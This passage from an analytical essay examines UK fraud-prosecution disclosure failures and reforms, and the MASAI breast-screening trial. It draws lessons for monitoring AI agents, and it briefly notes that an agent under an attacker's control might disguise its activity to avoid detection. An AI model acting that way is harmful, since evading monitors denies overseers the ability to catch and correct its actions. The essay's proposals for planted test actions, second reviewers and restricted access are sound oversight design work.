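Cases continued to collapse. The SFO dropped the G4S case in March 2023 and later dropped the London Mining case. In 2026, HMCPSI noted that several other cases were under review because of legacy systems and old ways of handling cases.

These failures are weak evidence against the reforms, because most of the mistakes behind them predate the changes. SFO cases can run for six years or more, so a case that began in 2023, under the new handbook, might not reach a jury until 2029 or later.

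Successful trials are also weak evidence that the fixes helped, because a prosecutor could win every trial while abandoning every case with a serious disclosure problem beforehand. In May 2023 HMCPSI credited the SFO with convictions in each of its last five trials, two months after the G4S prosecution collapsed. The G4S case did not affect that record because it never reached trial.

Disclosure problems have also caused fraud prosecutions outside the SFO to fail. In September 2023, a local authority failed in its prosecution of six people it had accused of fraudulently selling supposed energy-saving products to elderly and vulnerable people. Drystone Chambers, where five of the defence barristers practised, calls the case a "disclosure disaster" in *When Icarus didn’t fly (again)* (2023).

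A fraud trial at Derby Crown Court ran for three months before the court stayed the proceedings against all five defendants. 33 Bedford Row's *Jonathan Rose, Leading Mohammed Saqib, Defends in Multi-Handed Derby Fraud Case* attributes the stay to serious failures in handling and disclosure. The chambers acted for the defence, and its summary gives neither a date nor the amount of material. The case illustrates how late a disclosure failure can surface, but without those details it can't show that failures continued after the reforms or that volume causes them.

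### Written plans shared with the other side

The Balli team told the defence early how it would search, and had little trouble over its methods later. The Home Office notes that official guidance already requires disclosure management documents in the CPS's Crown Court cases, and that the SFO uses them routinely. But people who work in the courts told officials that these documents are sometimes not discussed at the plea and trial preparation hearing, where the judge first plans the trial.

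Fisher wanted the defence to receive the document at least seven days before that hearing. The government wants to run a pilot first, partly because a rigid deadline might encourage prosecutors to write worse documents. The SFO's backdated monitoring forms suggest this worry is reasonable.

A shared plan helps only if it mentions the problem, and the plan in G4S did not mention the punctuation fault. Fisher's proposal that the plan describe how the prosecution has tested its software would help more with such a fault than an earlier deadline.

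Fisher also wanted investigators and prosecutors to meet at least quarterly in complex cases. Ministers declined to set a timetable, arguing that it would create artificial checkpoints, and left the timing to professional judgement. Teams can therefore skip pointless meetings, but an overworked team may also skip useful ones.

### The Intensive Disclosure Regime

Fisher proposed a new court procedure, the Intensive Disclosure Regime, for the most serious and complex cases. A judge could put a case into it at the plea and trial preparation hearing, even if the prosecution had not asked. The prosecution would then update its disclosure management document with full details of how it had configured and used any advanced software, and the judge could order further explanation.

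The defence would have to reply in writing. It would identify the issues as they stood, say which parts of the approach it disputed and why, and propose search terms and further categories of material to review. The judge would try to settle the disagreements at a separate hearing, with the disclosure officer and the barristers present. The judge would also consider what the defence should be told about the prosecution's software, and whether the defence should have access to it.

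This would probably have helped in the Serco case by giving the defence a formal opportunity to ask for the divisional board papers its solicitors had already named in a letter. It might have helped in the G4S case if whoever described the software for the court had known about the punctuation rule. It would have helped less in the Unaoil case, where the SFO knew which documents the defence wanted and refused to copy them.

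A hearing devoted to disclosure could encourage judges to take as active a part in planning it as the judge in R v R, who helped to create years of unnecessary work. The defence may also have little reason to cooperate. HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate pointed out that defence lawyers must represent their clients' interests, which early engagement may not serve. Legal aid has paid for engagement before charge since 2021, but few lawyers claim it.

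Sir Brian Leveson supported the idea and suggested limiting it to cases that already qualify for special preparatory hearings because of their complexity, seriousness or likely length. In July 2026 the Home Office committed only to "exploring a pilot" and looking at similar measures already in use at Southwark Crown Court, where the Serco trial took place. Nobody yet knows whether the regime would prevent failures, or how much court time it would need.

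### Giving the defence everything

Fisher rejected the more radical idea of letting the defence search everything the prosecution holds. A company's servers contain private information about employees and customers, and confidential legal advice to other people. Somebody would have to remove this first, which would bring back much of the reading that open access was meant to avoid. The defence would then have to find the helpful documents itself, often on legal aid and without good software. Most of these problems had already arisen in R v R.

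Fisher instead proposed a much narrower power. In a case with one defendant, the prosecution could return copies of material that the defendant had previously owned, held or controlled, without listing each item. It would no longer have to search that material for anything helpful, but would have to reveal anything it happened to find. Before using the power, it would consider how easily it could redact the material, whether any was legally privileged, and whether the defendant could realistically review it. Restricting the power to one defendant's own files avoids giving that person a co-defendant's emails.

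The Home Office turned this down too. Returning the contents of a phone would usually mean extracting all of it, whereas the law requires investigators to take only what they need. Around 20,000 devices may be waiting for analysis at any time, and full extractions would lengthen the queue. This objection is good for phones but less convincing for a large email archive that investigators have already copied in full. There, a defendant who knows the business might find documents that no search term would.

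### Keeping the same people

The evidence for stable staffing comes mostly from G4S, where people left without recording why they had made decisions. Since then the SFO has deliberately been moving staff more often. From 2021 a group of senior managers began transferring people from less advanced cases to those nearing trial. HMCPSI thought this much better than the old system, under which the SFO accepted cases and then assigned almost nobody to them.

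But the SFO had also taken staff off G4S during a quiet period, and that team later ran out of time. The inspectors found that prioritisation had a negligible effect on progress in their five cases, but warned that the SFO must watch the cases that lose staff. They recommended that every case keep a minimum number of people. The SFO had still not produced the staffing model they had asked for in 2019.

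Money limits what the SFO can fix. In 2024, HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate urged the government to address the SFO's uncompetitive pay. In July 2026, the SFO's chair, Claire Bassett, wrote in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* that a "positive settlement" in the government's spending review had given the SFO the resources it needed. If staff are still leaving at the old rate in a few years, pay was probably not the main reason they left.

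### A second look from outside the team

Altman's most promising recommendation was for someone independent and experienced to audit disclosure at key points. The SFO already had a similar check, a peer review by an adviser who reported to its chief investigator. The adviser spent about three months on a case, examining the material and talking to team members individually, and finished with a list of actions.

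These reviews were thorough, but people did not use them much. HMCPSI found peer reviews in two of its five cases. When it spoke to two teams about theirs, it found a lack of awareness of the problems the reviewers had identified, and some staff dismissed the exercise as looking backwards. The reviews also took place before charge, and the inspectors saw no formal management oversight of disclosure afterwards, even though the defence statement arrives after charge and most of the trouble in G4S arose then.

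By 2024 the SFO had started asking senior lawyers and deputy heads of division from outside a case team to question the team about disclosure. The inspectors welcomed this but still recommended an independent review of every charged case. These reviews will probably be much more useful if reviewers open 200 rejected documents or run a search with a known answer, because they might then find something the team does not know. Reviewers who rely on the team's progress report will share the team's optimism.

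The SFO also holds a learning event after each case ends, so it can help only later cases. In 2023 the inspectors called learning from these events and from peer reviews "a missed opportunity".

### A randomised trial of second readings

None of this evidence compares similar cases with and without a second review, but medicine has a very good comparison. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast-screening scan, although fewer than one scan in a hundred leads to a cancer diagnosis. The MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether AI could decide which scans needed two readers.

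Just under 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. They were randomly assigned to either the usual two readings of their scans or the new system, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas.

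| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The new system cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. So the trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear scan and the next scheduled one. Some of these had grown since the scan, but others were visible on it and the readers missed them.

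The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. The true difference could plausibly range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The researchers aimed to show that the new system was no more than 20% worse than two readers, and it met that standard.

This is much stronger evidence than anything from the disclosure cases, but its conclusion is fairly narrow. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't support setting material aside unread, which a prosecutor with five million documents has to do. It also tested all the changes together, so the extra cancers detected could have come from the marks on the images, from concentrating second readings on high-risk scans, or from radiologists looking harder when they saw a high score.

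The software also had a relatively well-defined task. Scans are standardised images of the same part of the body, and a biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious area is cancer. A helpful email could be about almost anything, and lawyers disagree about which ones count. An attacker using an AI agent might also change how its activity looks to avoid detection, a problem that software looking for tumours doesn't face.

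The interval cancer count is the hardest part to copy. A missed tumour is usually discovered eventually, and Sweden keeps the records needed to find it, but a missed document may stay in the file forever. Planting documents could partly solve this problem. A prosecutor could randomly divide a large batch between ordinary review and a system that sends the highest-scoring documents to two people. The prosecutor would hide the same number of known disclosable documents in each half and count how many each method found. A company running AI agents could do this more easily, because it can create harmless test actions in large numbers and gets new material every day.

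### Block listing

Block listing saved the Balli team a lot of writing, but Fisher found that it had not eased the burden generally. The Attorney General's guidelines have emphasised block listing more since 2024. The Home Office plans to issue guidance on keeping the entries informative, as well as allowing metadata schedules alongside them.

This should reassure officers, but the effect on defendants is unknown. A fairly inexpensive experiment could answer much of that question. Researchers could take a finished case, give some defence lawyers the written descriptions and others the blocks with metadata, and see which group asked for more of the documents known to be helpful. If the lawyers with metadata did as well, there would be little reason to keep writing descriptions by hand.

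### Training and careers

The SFO trained a lot of people after 2021, though not always at the right time. Some staff learned to use Axcelerate before they had any cases on it, and many disliked the training videos. The SFO then designed a two-day course, which over 100 people had taken by the time HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI) reported in 2023. It also planned a more advanced course for another 50. A year later, HMCPSI still found a risk that some staff were not confident using the system.

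It is hard to tell whether the courses led anyone to miss fewer documents, because training records show only attendance and interviews show only whether people liked the training. The G4S punctuation rule was already in the guidance, so a course that repeated the guidance might have taught people nothing new. Asking trainees to search a practice file containing 20 known documents would teach them more about the software's faults and test whether the course had worked.

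The disclosure officer's career has changed more slowly. The SFO consulted over 100 staff on how to make the job more attractive, and by May 2023 it had several proposals but had not made a decision. In 2024 inspectors again recommended incentives, and the SFO was considering whether to make disclosure a separate profession. The inspectors added that public criticism of disclosure officers in recent reviews had put people off the job. This is perhaps a reason for reviews to spend more time on the managers who chose an inexperienced officer.

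Fisher recommended a formal accreditation for senior disclosure officers across all agencies. The government agreed with the aim but declined to create one, after police warned that it could be expensive and discourage people from applying. Instead, it will set minimum learning standards for new recruits, investigators and disclosure officers, and consider optional advanced modules.

### Collecting less

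Investigators can also reduce the reading by seizing less material. In 2019 inspectors found a large backlog in the SFO's digital forensic unit and poor relations between the unit and the case teams. By 2023 most of the backlog had gone, and forensic staff were joining searches and advising which devices to seize. HMCPSI thought this could save considerable resources, but the unit also had new managers, a better computer system and less work because of the pandemic, so the advice may have done only a little to reduce the backlog.

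The SFO also began to limit how many cases it took on. It held some in its intelligence division until a team was free, and delayed some charging decisions until trials had finished. This resembles curl's month without security reports and has a similar drawback. While a case is on hold, evidence can go stale, and victims and suspects wait longer.

Seizing fewer devices carries a different risk, because a device left behind may be the one that would have cleared the suspect, and sampling can't cover material that investigators never took. Duplicates, such as a second backup of the same server, are probably the safest material to leave out. Limiting an AI agent's access is a more attractive equivalent. An agent that can't use the payments system is less useful, but its operator no longer has to review any payments.

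### The fixes compared

| Fix | Best evidence | Strength | Nearest equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan shared early | The Balli defendants raised few objections to a method they had seen in advance, but a shared plan did not reveal the G4S search fault | Fairly weak | Publish what the monitoring covers, how it is set up and how it performed in tests |
| Intensive Disclosure Regime | None yet; the Home Office is exploring a pilot | Untested | An outside assessor who can question the operator before a large deployment |
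| Full access for the other side | R v R produced years of delay, although defendants do know what to look for | Some evidence against | Let people affected by an agent request the relevant logs, without opening all of them |
| Stable staffing | The G4S team could not explain decisions by people who had left | Moderate where records are poor | A named owner for each agent, and recorded reasons for changes to its limits |
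| Independent review of a case | HMCPSI found thorough reviews that case teams made little use of | Weak so far | An auditor who tests the filter and reads rejected items directly |
| Second readings for high-risk items | The MASAI trial: 44% fewer readings, more cancers found and no clear rise in missed ones | Strong for breast screening, unknown elsewhere | Two reviewers for the riskiest actions, and one for the other actions that people review |
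| Block listing with metadata | The Balli team avoided describing most of 140,000 documents | Strong for saving time, unknown for finding documents | Group routine actions in the log, with searchable details of each |
| Training and better careers | HMCPSI found more training, without a measure of missed documents | Weak | Practice sessions with planted dangerous actions, scored by how many people catch |
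| Collecting less | The SFO's forensic backlog shrank, for several possible reasons | Weak for disclosure | Restrict the files, networks and accounts an agent can reach |
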